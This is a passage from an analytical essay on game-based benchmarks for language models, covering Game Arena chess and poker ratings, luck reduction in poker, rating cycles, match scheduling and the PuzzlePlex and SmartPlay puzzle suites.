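The chess and poker rankings are only weakly correlated, with a rank correlation of 0.16. The ten models that played both games form 45 pairs, and 19 of them finished in opposite orders. In 13 of the 19, the intervals don't overlap in either game, so the reversals are very unlikely to be due to luck. For example, Gemini 3 Pro was far ahead of GPT-5.2 in chess, but it lost money at poker while GPT-5.2 won the most. The other six reversals could be due to chance, including the one between o3 and GPT-5.2, whose chess intervals overlap.

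Poker adds both hidden cards and cards still to be dealt, so comparing it with chess cannot isolate the effect of either. The prompts, the length of the history and the scoring also differ between the two games. The reversals therefore don't show that some models plan well and others handle chance well.

Some of the poker losses look like simple strategic errors. When the opponent opened with a raise, Gemini 3 Pro folded 44% of the time and re-raised only 6% of the time, which is too cautious for a two-player game. GPT-5 mini made the opposite mistake, raising with 98% of its hands when it acted first, and it lost more than any other model.

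### Why poker takes so many hands

GPT-5.2 played 180,000 hands, and its interval still extends 7 big blinds per 100 hands to either side. If σ is the standard deviation of the result of one hand, then

1.96 × σ/√180,000 ≈ 0.07, so σ ≈ 15 big blinds.

GPT-5.2's average profit was 0.47 big blinds per hand. With a standard deviation of 15 big blinds per hand, distinguishing this profit from zero takes about (1.96 × 15/0.47)² ≈ 3,900 hands, and distinguishing a profit of 0.1 big blinds takes about 86,000. In chess, if two players are equal, there is only about a 3% chance (2/2⁶) that either one wins six decisive games in a row, so a large difference in strength shows up within a few games.

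Even after 20,000 hands, the margin of error is about ±21 big blinds per 100 hands, so many of the pairwise results are uncertain. The noise also depends on playing style. Grok 4's margin is three times Gemini 3 Pro's after the same number of hands, probably because Grok 4 re-raised far more often and so played for bigger pots.

These figures already reflect one method of reducing luck. Game Arena shuffles the cards for each episode in advance, and the models play it twice, swapping seats and cards. Suppose model A wins 30 big blinds with a strong hand, and model B wins only 22 with the same cards. A's net gain of 8 reflects how the two models played, since both had the same opportunity. This works because the models keep no memory between episodes, whereas people might recognise the cards. Some luck remains because the models act differently the second time, so the two episodes diverge.

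A method called AIVAT removes more luck by calculation. Whenever a card appears, AIVAT subtracts from a player's result the difference between the estimated value of the new position and the average estimated value over all the cards that could have come. Suppose two players have each bet 100 big blinds, and A wins with 20% of the possible last cards. A's average result is 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 100 = −60. If a winning card comes, A wins 100 and AIVAT subtracts 160. If a losing card comes, A loses 100 and AIVAT adds 40, so A's adjusted result is −60 in both cases.

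The adjustments average to zero even if the estimated values are wrong, so AIVAT doesn't favour either player. Bad estimates only reduce the amount of luck it removes. AIVAT can also adjust for a player's own random choices, such as whether to bluff, but only if the player's probabilities for those choices are known.

AIVAT is therefore most useful against a program whose strategy is available. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) use it in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* to score language models against GTO Wizard AI, a poker program that plays close to an equilibrium. They report that AIVAT gives the same precision with a tenth of the hands. In a match between two language models, whose probabilities of choosing each action are unknown, it could adjust only for the cards.

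### Standings in late 2026

Newer results come from Plomecka, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Schedule, Rank, Profile*. They rate 39 models in chess up to 11 November 2026 and 28 in poker up to 8 October. The poker ratings now count won and lost episodes instead of big blinds, so they are not comparable with February's. Like GTBench's scoring of Kuhn poker, they ignore how much a player won. This table shows a selection of the models:

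| Model | Chess rating | Place of 39 | Poker rating | Place of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1,648 | 1 | – | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1,459 | 2 | 353 | 11 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1,437 | 3 | 439 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1,343 | 6 | 0 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,315 | 7 | 187 | 27 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,245 | 9 | 412 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1,134 | 13 | 417 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 763 | 23 | 379 | 4 |
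| Claude Opus 5 | 693 | 26 | 375 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50 | 38 | 352 | 12 |

Gemini 4 Carbon's lead in chess is much larger than the margin of error. In poker, the top three models' error intervals overlap, so their order is uncertain.

The models' chess and poker rankings are more similar than they were in February. Across the 28 models that played both games, the rank correlation is 0.34, or 0.58 without Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Those two did so much worse in poker than in chess that luck cannot explain the difference, but most models that are good at one game are at least fairly good at the other.

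Poker ratings are much closer together than chess ratings. GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 corresponds to an expected score of 99% in chess but only 59% in a poker episode. Luck narrows the gap in poker, as the 0.4 rule did in the stone duel, so the 59% doesn't mean that the two models are nearly equal in poker skill.

### What one rating hides

Like Elo, Bradley–Terry ratings assume a single scale of strength. Cycles, in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, break this assumption. Suppose one rock-paper-scissors player always chooses rock, another always chooses paper and a third always chooses scissors. Each beats one opponent and loses to the other, so all three get the same rating. The ratings predict an even match between any two players, although the same one wins every time.

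If a second player who always chooses scissors joins, rock beats two of its three opponents and paper beats only one. With a draw counted as half a win, the best-fitting ratings put rock about 183 points above paper, which gives rock an expected score of 74% against paper. But no player has changed strategy, and rock still loses to paper every time.

Game Arena's February poker results contain a similar mismatch. GPT-5 mini finished 80 big blinds per 100 hands below Gemini 3 Pro overall, but it won 65% of their matches. Its heavy losses to other models also raised their scores. Poker winnings add up to zero, so GPT-5 mini's loss of 95 big blinds per 100 hands gave the other nine models an average profit of about 10.5. Without GPT-5 mini, their average would have been zero, and a model with a small profit, such as Gemini 3 Flash, might have shown a loss.

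An apparent cycle may also be noise. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues found no cycles in the full set of 31,472 Werewolf games, but random samples of 1,000 games averaged about two cycles each.

Models can instead be tested against fixed opponents, as Provost and colleagues do. *BotzoneBench* (2026) replaces tournaments between language models with games against a graded series of game-playing programs. A model's score therefore doesn't change when new models arrive, though it still depends on which programs the designers chose.

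### Scheduling matches and combining ten games

Game Arena now has ten games, and having every pair of models play equally often would be expensive. A poker episode costs about $35 and a chess game about $8. Poker accounts for 20% of the episodes that Plomecka and colleagues analyse but 73% of the cost.

Their scheduler spends less on pairs whose order is already clear. It regularly fits ratings to the results so far and calculates a confidence q = Φ(|d|/√V) for each pair. Here d is the difference in their ratings, V is its estimated variance and Φ is the normal distribution function. Every pair starts with a target of T episodes in each order of play. Once q passes 0.95, the target falls to

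T·(1 − x³), where x = 20(q − 0.95).

If T is 100, a confidence of 0.98 reduces the target to 78, and a confidence of 0.99 reduces it to 48. The scheduler ran 147,015 episodes, 62% fewer than equal play would have required. That percentage slightly overstates the saving, because the scheduler counted each episode of the two team games as four results and so reached high confidence too early.

Plomecka and colleagues tested the scheduler on a complete chess tournament of 6,120 games between 18 models. Using 24% of the games, it ranked 98.9% of model pairs in the same order as the full tournament, compared with 97.9% when the same number of games was spread evenly. The scheduler always identified the same top five models as the full tournament, while spreading games evenly did so only 55% of the time. The scheduler could not determine which of the top two models was better, but they were only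 7 points apart in the full tournament.

A single Bradley–Terry fit then combines the ten games, giving each the same total weight. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 424 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 361, Claude Fable 5.2 with 356 and GPT-6 Astra with 313. These remain the top four if any one game is left out.

The combined rating hides large differences between games. Gemini 4 Carbon ranks first in Four in a Row, a version of Connect Four, but last of 39 models in Dots and Boxes, where players draw lines to complete squares. Neither game involves chance or hidden information, so those factors can't explain the difference. Carbon also produced far more text per turn in Dots and Boxes than any other model, and some of its losses may have come from running into limits rather than from bad moves. The ratings don't distinguish the two. *A Statistical Framework for Game-Based AI Evaluation*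 proposes separating them by modelling timeouts and repeated illegal moves apart from the results of completed games.

In an earlier release, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly equal combined ratings of 247 and 243. Against each other, Opus won 54 of 68 games of checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action, but Sol won all eight games of chess and 118 of 200 poker episodes.

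Ratings also moved when the models had not changed. After 16 new models joined and eight existing ones received new connecting software, GPT-5.5 fell from 311 to 284, a larger drop than its intervals account for. The eight models with new software gained between 21 and 101 points. The schedule also affects ratings, because a model's combined rating depends on how many of its games are against closely matched opponents. In simulations where the scheduler concentrated more heavily on closely matched pairs, the top three models ended 61 to 71 points lower.

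To describe what each model is good at, Plomecka and colleagues asked 15 AI researchers to rate how much each game requires each of six skills, such as planning and reasoning about uncertainty. A model's score for a skill is the average of its game results, weighted by those ratings. A high score for reasoning about uncertainty therefore means the model did well in games the researchers thought required it, which is weaker evidence of the skill than a test of that skill alone.

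The suite lacks the games needed for such a test. Dark Hex, in which players build a path across a board without seeing the opponent's stones, has hidden information but no chance. Comparing it with ordinary Hex would come close to isolating the effect of hidden information, but ordinary Hex is not among the ten games. The suite also has no two-player game with chance events and no hidden information, such as backgammon.

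### Chess without an opponent

Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) avoids the problems of a changing pool by removing the opponent. It has 100 positions, each with one best move according to the chess engine Stockfish. A model receives only the position and earns a point if it submits that move.

A program created the positions by playing six random moves for each side, which keeps a model from relying on memorised openings, and then letting Stockfish finish the game at a randomly chosen strength. Stockfish then searched at full strength for positions where only one move was best and the player had missed it. The program discarded most of the obvious captures.

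A model's score on the puzzles does not depend on which other models take part. The score is still imprecise, since 50% on 100 puzzles has a 95% interval of about 40% to 60%. When the benchmark appeared in December 2025, no leading model reached 40%. Five experienced human players each tried 20 of the puzzles, and the best two each solved 75%, although one was rated 2400 and the other 2035. Twenty puzzles are too few to rank them reliably.

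The puzzles test a narrower skill than full games. The model doesn't have to follow a plan over many moves or keep track of a long game, and it is never given the quiet positions where several moves are equally good. A wrong answer also lowers the score by only one point in a hundred, while one blunder in a full game can undo forty good moves.

Unfinished answers can affect puzzle scores too. An audit in October 2026 found that several Claude configurations often reached their output limit without submitting a move. Epoch AI's new version prompts a model to continue if its answer is cut off, and asks for an immediate move if it reaches the limit.

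## PuzzlePlex: all four categories in one benchmark

Every game in Game Arena has an opponent, so we can't tell from its results how the same models would do alone. PuzzlePlex, which Long and colleagues released in October 2025, covers all four kinds of game. The models it tests score much higher in two-player games than in deterministic solo puzzles. This gap may not mean that they handle opponents better than they plan, because the two kinds of score measure different things and one solo puzzle with an odd result accounts for much of the difference.

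### Four of the fifteen puzzles

PuzzlePlex has 15 puzzles, each at an easy and a normal level:

| Category | Number of puzzles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Solo, deterministic | 3 | TidyTower |
| Solo, stochastic | 3 | RubyRisks |
| Two-player, deterministic | 7 | CardNim |
| Two-player, stochastic | 2 | LargerTarget |

Two of the seven deterministic two-player puzzles are picture versions of others in the group.

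TidyTower is a stack of cubes, each with red, yellow, blue and green sides in the same order. The player turns cubes until every front has the same colour. Under the rules in Sanchorawala's *Tidy Towers*, turning a cube also turns every cube above it, unless the player holds one of them in place. Suppose the fronts of three cubes are red, green and red, and a quarter turn changes a green front to red. The player can finish in one move by turning the middle cube while holding the top one. Without the hold, the top cube would turn from red to yellow.

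In RubyRisks, the player knows the total number of rubies in a row of boxes but not how many each box holds. The player requests a number of rubies from each box in turn and receives that many, or nothing if the box holds fewer. If three boxes hold 11, 9 and 10 rubies, requests for 10, 8 and 12 earn 18.

CardNim resembles the stone duel, but each player can remove only the numbers of stones shown on their cards and can use each card once. Whoever takes the last stone wins, and a player with no playable card loses. *Card Nim*, a puzzle column in the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, works through a game with ten stones. If both players hold the cards 1 to 4, the second player can force a win. If both also hold a 5, the first player can force a win by starting with the 4. According to the column, dynamic programming solves the two-player game by working upwards from small positions,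 as the stone recursions did.

In LargerTarget, players take turns drawing coins at random from bags. They know what the bags contain but not which bag is which. Suppose one bag holds coins worth 1 and 2, the other holds 3 and 4, and each player draws once. After seeing the first player's coin, the second player knows which bag is richer and draws from it. The first player wins only by drawing the 4, which happens a quarter of the time. MaxTarget is a solo puzzle with the same bags. A player with two draws collects 6 on average by choosing the second bag after seeing the first coin, compared with 5 by choosing both bags in advance.

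### Direct play and programs

Long and colleagues tested 11 models from late 2024 and early 2025 in two ways. In direct play, a model read the puzzle and replied with its moves. Each model tried ten versions of every solo puzzle at each level, and each pair of models played ten games of every two-player puzzle. In program mode, a model wrote 32 programs for each puzzle, which then played without further help.

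PuzzlePlex covers all four categories only in program mode. Direct play excludes the stochastic puzzles because their results vary so much that reliable averages would need too many runs. Even without them, direct play required $903 in fees and 165 hours of computing on the researchers' own hardware, compared with $65 and 15 hours for program mode.

These are some of its average scores at the normal level. The hand-written strategies are conventional programs, one for each puzzle.

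| Player | Solo, deterministic | Solo, stochastic | Two-player, deterministic | Two-player, stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written strategies | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| o4-mini | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.25 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| grok-3-mini | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.16 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

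The models' programs come close to the hand-written strategies in deterministic two-player games but score less than half as much in deterministic solo puzzles. Direct play shows a similar pattern. These are the normal-level scores, with the distance that each 95% interval extends to either side:

| Player | Solo, deterministic | Two-player, deterministic |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written strategies | 0.83 ± 0.74 | 0.60 ± 0.34 |
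| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.48 ± 1.04 | 0.66 ± 0.14 |
| o4-mini | 0.44 ± 1.14 | 0.68 ± 0.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.44 ± 1.02 | 0.67 ± 0.13 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.35 ± 0.94 | 0.45 ± 0.09 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.25 ± 0.58 | 0.68 ± 0.11 |

Several models outscored the hand-written strategies in the two-player games, and none did in the solo puzzles.

### Why two-player scores are higher

Solo and two-player scores have different scales. Some solo puzzles are pass or fail. In the other solo puzzles, the best player gets 1 and the rest score in proportion, so a sightseeing tour worth half as much as the best one scores 0.5. If most players fail a solo puzzle, the average is close to 0.

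A two-player score is a win rate against the other models and the hand-written strategies. The two players in each game share one point, so the average over all players must be about one half, however well or badly they play. In direct play at the normal level, the 11 models and the hand-written strategies averaged 0.49. In the single-player puzzles, the models alone averaged 0.27.

Weak opponents raise the better models' scores above 0.5 in the two-player games. A player that always beats the four weakest of its eleven opponents and breaks even with the other seven scores (4 + 3.5)/11 = 0.68, the same as o4-mini. Harder positions don't necessarily lower a model's win rate, because its opponent faces them too. Between the easy and normal levels, DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 0.64 to 0.48 in the single-player puzzles but stayed at 0.66 in the two-player games.

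At the normal level, GPT-4.1's programs averaged 0.72 in deterministic two-player games, almost the same as the hand-written strategies' 0.75. But by Long and colleagues' figures, they won only about 9% of their games against those strategies, while o4-mini's programs won about 35%. Much of the models' success therefore came from beating each other's programs, many of which didn't work. None of the programs written by Phi-4, the weakest model, finished a game normally.

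The hand-written strategies are also an uneven standard for comparison. At the easy level, they play at random in six of the seven text-based two-player games. In CardNim at the normal level, the strategy, which supposedly uses dynamic programming, scored only 0.25. If both players hold the same cards, one side can always force a win, so a perfect player who goes first in half the games must win at least half of them. The low score suggests that the program probably contains a mistake.

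Random play sometimes beat the models. In MaxMaximalCocktails, players take turns declaring two drugs incompatible. A maximal cocktail is a safe combination to which no other drug can be added safely, and a player who reduces the number of these cocktails loses. At the easy level, the random strategy scored 0.83 in direct play, while the best model scored 0.59. The random strategy presumably picks from the legal moves, whereas a model has to count the cocktails itself to know whether a move is legal. In SudoKill, where players lose by breaking a Sudoku rule, random play equalled the best model's score of 0.75.

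Illegal moves explain much of the models' weakness in SudoKill. At the normal level, GPT-4.1's score rose from 0.10 to 0.70 when it received a list of legal moves. A model can therefore win many of these games by making fewer illegal moves than its opponent, without predicting the opponent's moves.

Some of the games also give players little opportunity to plan. In direct play, each player had fewer than two turns on average in CardNim and in MaxMaximalCocktails.

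### The TidyTower result

The solo deterministic scores come from three puzzles. At the easy level, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0 in TidyTower, 0.91 in planning a sightseeing tour and 1.00 in counting safe combinations of drugs. The average is 0.64 with a standard error of 0.32. With only three values, a 95% interval extends about 4.3 standard errors each way, so it runs from about −0.74 to 2.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-R1's scores on these three puzzles are much more certain than that, but they provide almost no evidence of how it would do on other solo puzzles.

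TidyTower lowers the averages most. In direct play, 10 of the 11 models scored 0 at both levels. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, one of the weaker models, scored 0.20 at the normal level.

In a further test, Long and colleagues left the model's earlier inputs and outputs out of the prompt. GPT-4.1's scores on TidyTower rose from 0 to 1.00 at the easy level and 0.90 at the normal level, and o4-mini's rose from 0 to 1.00 at both. Long and colleagues suggest that earlier reasoning had misled the models. But they also report that TidyTower takes exactly one turn, in which the model submits its whole solution. A one-turn puzzle has no earlier turns to leave out, so the two prompts should have been the same.

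The format of the answers doesn't explain the zeros, because 99% of TidyTower attempts ended normally. Perhaps the version without history asked for one rotation at a time and showed the new tower after each. That would be much easier, since the model wouldn't have to track a long series of rotations. Supplying a list of legal moves also raised o4-mini's score, to 1.00 at the easy level and 0.60 at the normal level. Such a list makes more sense for choosing a single move than for writing out a whole solution.

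The published rules may have contributed. Under them, holding a cube turns "the selected cube and all cubes below it", but in Sanchorawala's rules and in PuzzlePlex's own example, the cubes below stay still. The example also turns a yellow front to red with one quarter turn, when this takes three. A model that followed the written rule would submit solutions that look correct but fail. It could detect the discrepancy if it could see the tower after each rotation.

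The example for MaxMaximalCocktails is wrong too. It has three drugs, and the players have declared drug 1 incompatible with drug 2, and drug 2 with drug 3. The maximal cocktails are then {1, 3} and {2}, but the count in the example is three. According to the example, the next player must lose, but that player can win by declaring drugs 1 and 3 incompatible. This move is legal because it leaves three cocktails of one drug each, and it wins because no pairs remain for the opponent. If the models received these descriptions, some of their mistakes may have come from the instructions.

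Removing the history from the TidyTower prompt reverses the comparison between solo and two-player play. The normal-level solo average rises from 0.44 to 0.77 for o4-mini and from 0.35 to 0.65 for GPT-4.1, which puts each model's solo average above its two-player score. PuzzlePlex therefore doesn't show that models handle opponents better than solo puzzles.

### Which puzzles involve chance?

Long and colleagues use the same definition of a stochastic game as the first section, but several puzzles don't fit their labels:

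| Puzzle | Label | What the player doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| RubyRisks | solo, stochastic | how many rubies each box already holds |
| ExclusivityProbes | solo, stochastic | where hidden particles already are |
| MaxTarget | solo, stochastic | which bag is which, and which coin will come out |
| BeatOrBomb | two-player, stochastic | what the opponent is choosing at the same moment |
| LargerTarget | two-player, stochastic | which bag is which, and which coin will come out |
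| Superply | two-player, deterministic | which hints will come next |

Only two of the five "stochastic" puzzles, MaxTarget and LargerTarget, have chance events during play. The other three involve hidden information or simultaneous moves, which GTBench also grouped with chance.

The original version of RubyRisks, *Ruby Risks* in Communications of the ACM, asks how many rubies a player can guarantee, which does not require probabilities. With 30 rubies in three boxes and all requests made in advance, the player can guarantee 10 by asking each box for 10, because at least one box must hold that many. If the player also knows that one box has exactly four more rubies than another, asking each box for 12 guarantees 12.

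PuzzlePlex instead rewards a high average, which depends on how the rubies are usually divided. Asking each box for 9 earns 27 if the boxes hold about 10 each, but only 9 if one box holds everything. The rules don't specify which is more likely, so a program's score depends partly on how well the model guessed the way the designers usually divide the rubies.

In Superply, players try to build a path across a grid. On each turn, a hint such as "product contains digit 6" limits which squares the player may claim. In Shasha and Stanton's version, in *The Superply Games*, the hints come from a pile of cards. A player who sees the current hint but not the next faces much the same uncertainty as a backgammon player who sees only the current roll. Superply and its picture version therefore involve uncertainty about the future, even though they are in the deterministic category.

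In PuzzlePlex, MaxTarget and LargerTarget come closest to being the same game with and without an opponent. But the published program scores are averages for each category, so they don't show how the models did on this pair. TidyTower could provide another comparison, because Sanchorawala also describes a two-player version. The players alternate rotations, may not turn a cube that either of them has already turned, and compete to bring the tower closest to tidy.

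### Differences between models

Scores in different categories are on different scales, but models can be compared within a category because they face the same puzzles and scoring. The order of the models still changes from one category to another. In program mode at the normal level, the 11 models' ranks correlate at about 0.9 between the two deterministic categories, but only about 0.3 between the two stochastic categories.

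In the single-player stochastic puzzles, DeepSeek-V3 scored 0.35 and grok-3-mini 0.12. In the two-player stochastic games, grok-3-mini scored 0.62 and DeepSeek-V3 0.40. Scores between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5. With 32 programs for each puzzle, the standard error of the difference is therefore at most about 0.07 in the single-player category and 0.09 in the two-player category. The gaps are 0.23 and 0.22, so luck in sampling programs is unlikely to explain the change in ranking. The cause may still be as simple as one model getting the required format wrong for one puzzle.

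The models' ranking also changes between direct play and program mode. Unlike GPT-4.1, o4-mini reasons at length before it replies. GPT-4.1 won 28.6% of its decided games against o4-mini in direct play, but its programs won 50.2%. Although the program figure also includes the stochastic games, the difference suggests that o4-mini's advantage depended largely on reasoning before each move.

### Choosing moves or writing a program

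Long and colleagues conclude that the models find writing programs harder than playing directly. DeepSeek-R1's average score in the single-player deterministic puzzles fell from 0.48 in direct play to 0.25 when it wrote programs. Many programs failed before their strategy could affect the result. Only 61% of runs with o4-mini's programs and 57% with GPT-4.1's ended normally. Only 19% of QwQ-32B's did, mainly because 54% ended in syntax errors.

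Program averages therefore depend on both how good the strategy is and how often the code works. If failed programs score zero and o4-mini's programs fail equally often in every category, its working programs average about 0.79 (0.48/0.61) in the solo stochastic puzzles, almost the same as the hand-written strategies.

Picking the best of a model's 32 programs raises the scores. In the solo stochastic puzzles, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 both reached 0.93 this way, well above the hand-written strategies' 0.80. In the solo deterministic puzzles, they reached only 0.52 and 0.48. A user who can test programs before relying on one would also benefit, but scoring the best program on the same tests used to choose it exaggerates the gain. If 32 programs each had an independent 50% chance of solving each of ten levels, the best would solve at least eight about 83% of the time. Testing the chosen program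 on new levels would remove this bias. The solo stochastic scores should be less biased, because each program played 100 times.

The models in PuzzlePlex wrote their programs without seeing how the programs performed. Programs do better when models can revise them. *AutoHarness* let Gemini 2.5 Flash improve its code over up to 256 rounds. Across 16 single-player games, the resulting programs beat GPT-5.2 with high reasoning effort in three, lost in five and tied in eight. The experiment left out two-player games because a good program for them often has to search through the opponent's possible replies. PuzzlePlex's programs still score highest in two-player games, as one would expect if the high scores come from how the games are scored rather than how difficult they are.

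*Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) compares the two approaches on 31 video-game tasks using one model, Qwen3.8-27B. Programs made 32% progress on average, compared with 26% for the best method of direct control, and did better on 20 of the tasks. If the two approaches were equally good, programs would still win at least 20 of 31 tasks about 7% of the time. Part of the gain may also come from extra attempts, since programs had up to eight attempts of 60 seconds each, while direct control had one of 180 seconds.

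A model can also write the rules of a game as code and let a search program choose the moves. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing* (2025), a Google DeepMind team had a model translate written rules and example games into a simulator, which Monte Carlo tree search then used to look ahead. This method played better than the model did when it chose moves itself. It also prevents illegal moves if the simulator is correct.

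*When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reproduced the advantage in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four but found a weakness in how the DeepMind team had checked the simulators. The team had measured how accurately a simulator predicted the results of moves in random games. Suppose a special capture is possible in one random position out of a thousand. A simulator without that rule would be 99.9% accurate, but a player relying on it would lose to any opponent who knew how to set up the capture.

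### SmartPlay and later collections

PuzzlePlex's closest predecessor is *SmartPlay* (Wu, Tang and colleagues, 2023), which also mixed solo and two-player games, with and without chance. It tested language models on six games: choosing between two slot machines, rock-paper-scissors, the Tower of Hanoi, delivering messages while avoiding enemies, and two games of survival or exploration, Crafter and Minecraft. With human performance set at 1, the newer of two GPT-4 versions scored 1.00 with the slot machines, 0.91 in rock-paper-scissors and 0.83 in the Tower of Hanoi, but only 0.26 in Crafter.

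The rock-paper-scissors opponent chose each move with a fixed hidden probability, so the same move was best in all 50 rounds. A player could find that move by trying all three and tracking the results. GPT-4's high score therefore shows that it could learn from past results, but not that it could predict an opponent who adapts.

Wu and colleagues also scored nine abilities separately, using the kind of weighted average that Plomecka and colleagues later used for Game Arena. For understanding chance, a game gets a rating of 3 if chance is central, 2 if it is present but not central, and 1 if there is none. Because the lowest rating is 1 instead of 0, the Tower of Hanoi, which involves no chance, counts towards a model's score for this ability with a third of the weight of the slot machines.

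In the Tower of Hanoi, most models could write the full solution from the starting position but began making mistakes after a few moves. Wu and colleagues suspect that the training data included the standard solution but few positions from the middle of the game. Requiring the whole solution at once can therefore give a different result from requiring one move at a time, and this may also have happened in TidyTower.

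Later work has not settled how to sort games. In October 2026, the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still repeated GTBench's conclusion about deterministic and probabilistic games. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) sorts its collection of about 360 games more carefully. It separates games with hidden information from those without, which include 133 deterministic games and 61 games with chance. But 317 of the games are for two players and only one is for a single player, so the collection can't show how much an opponent matters.
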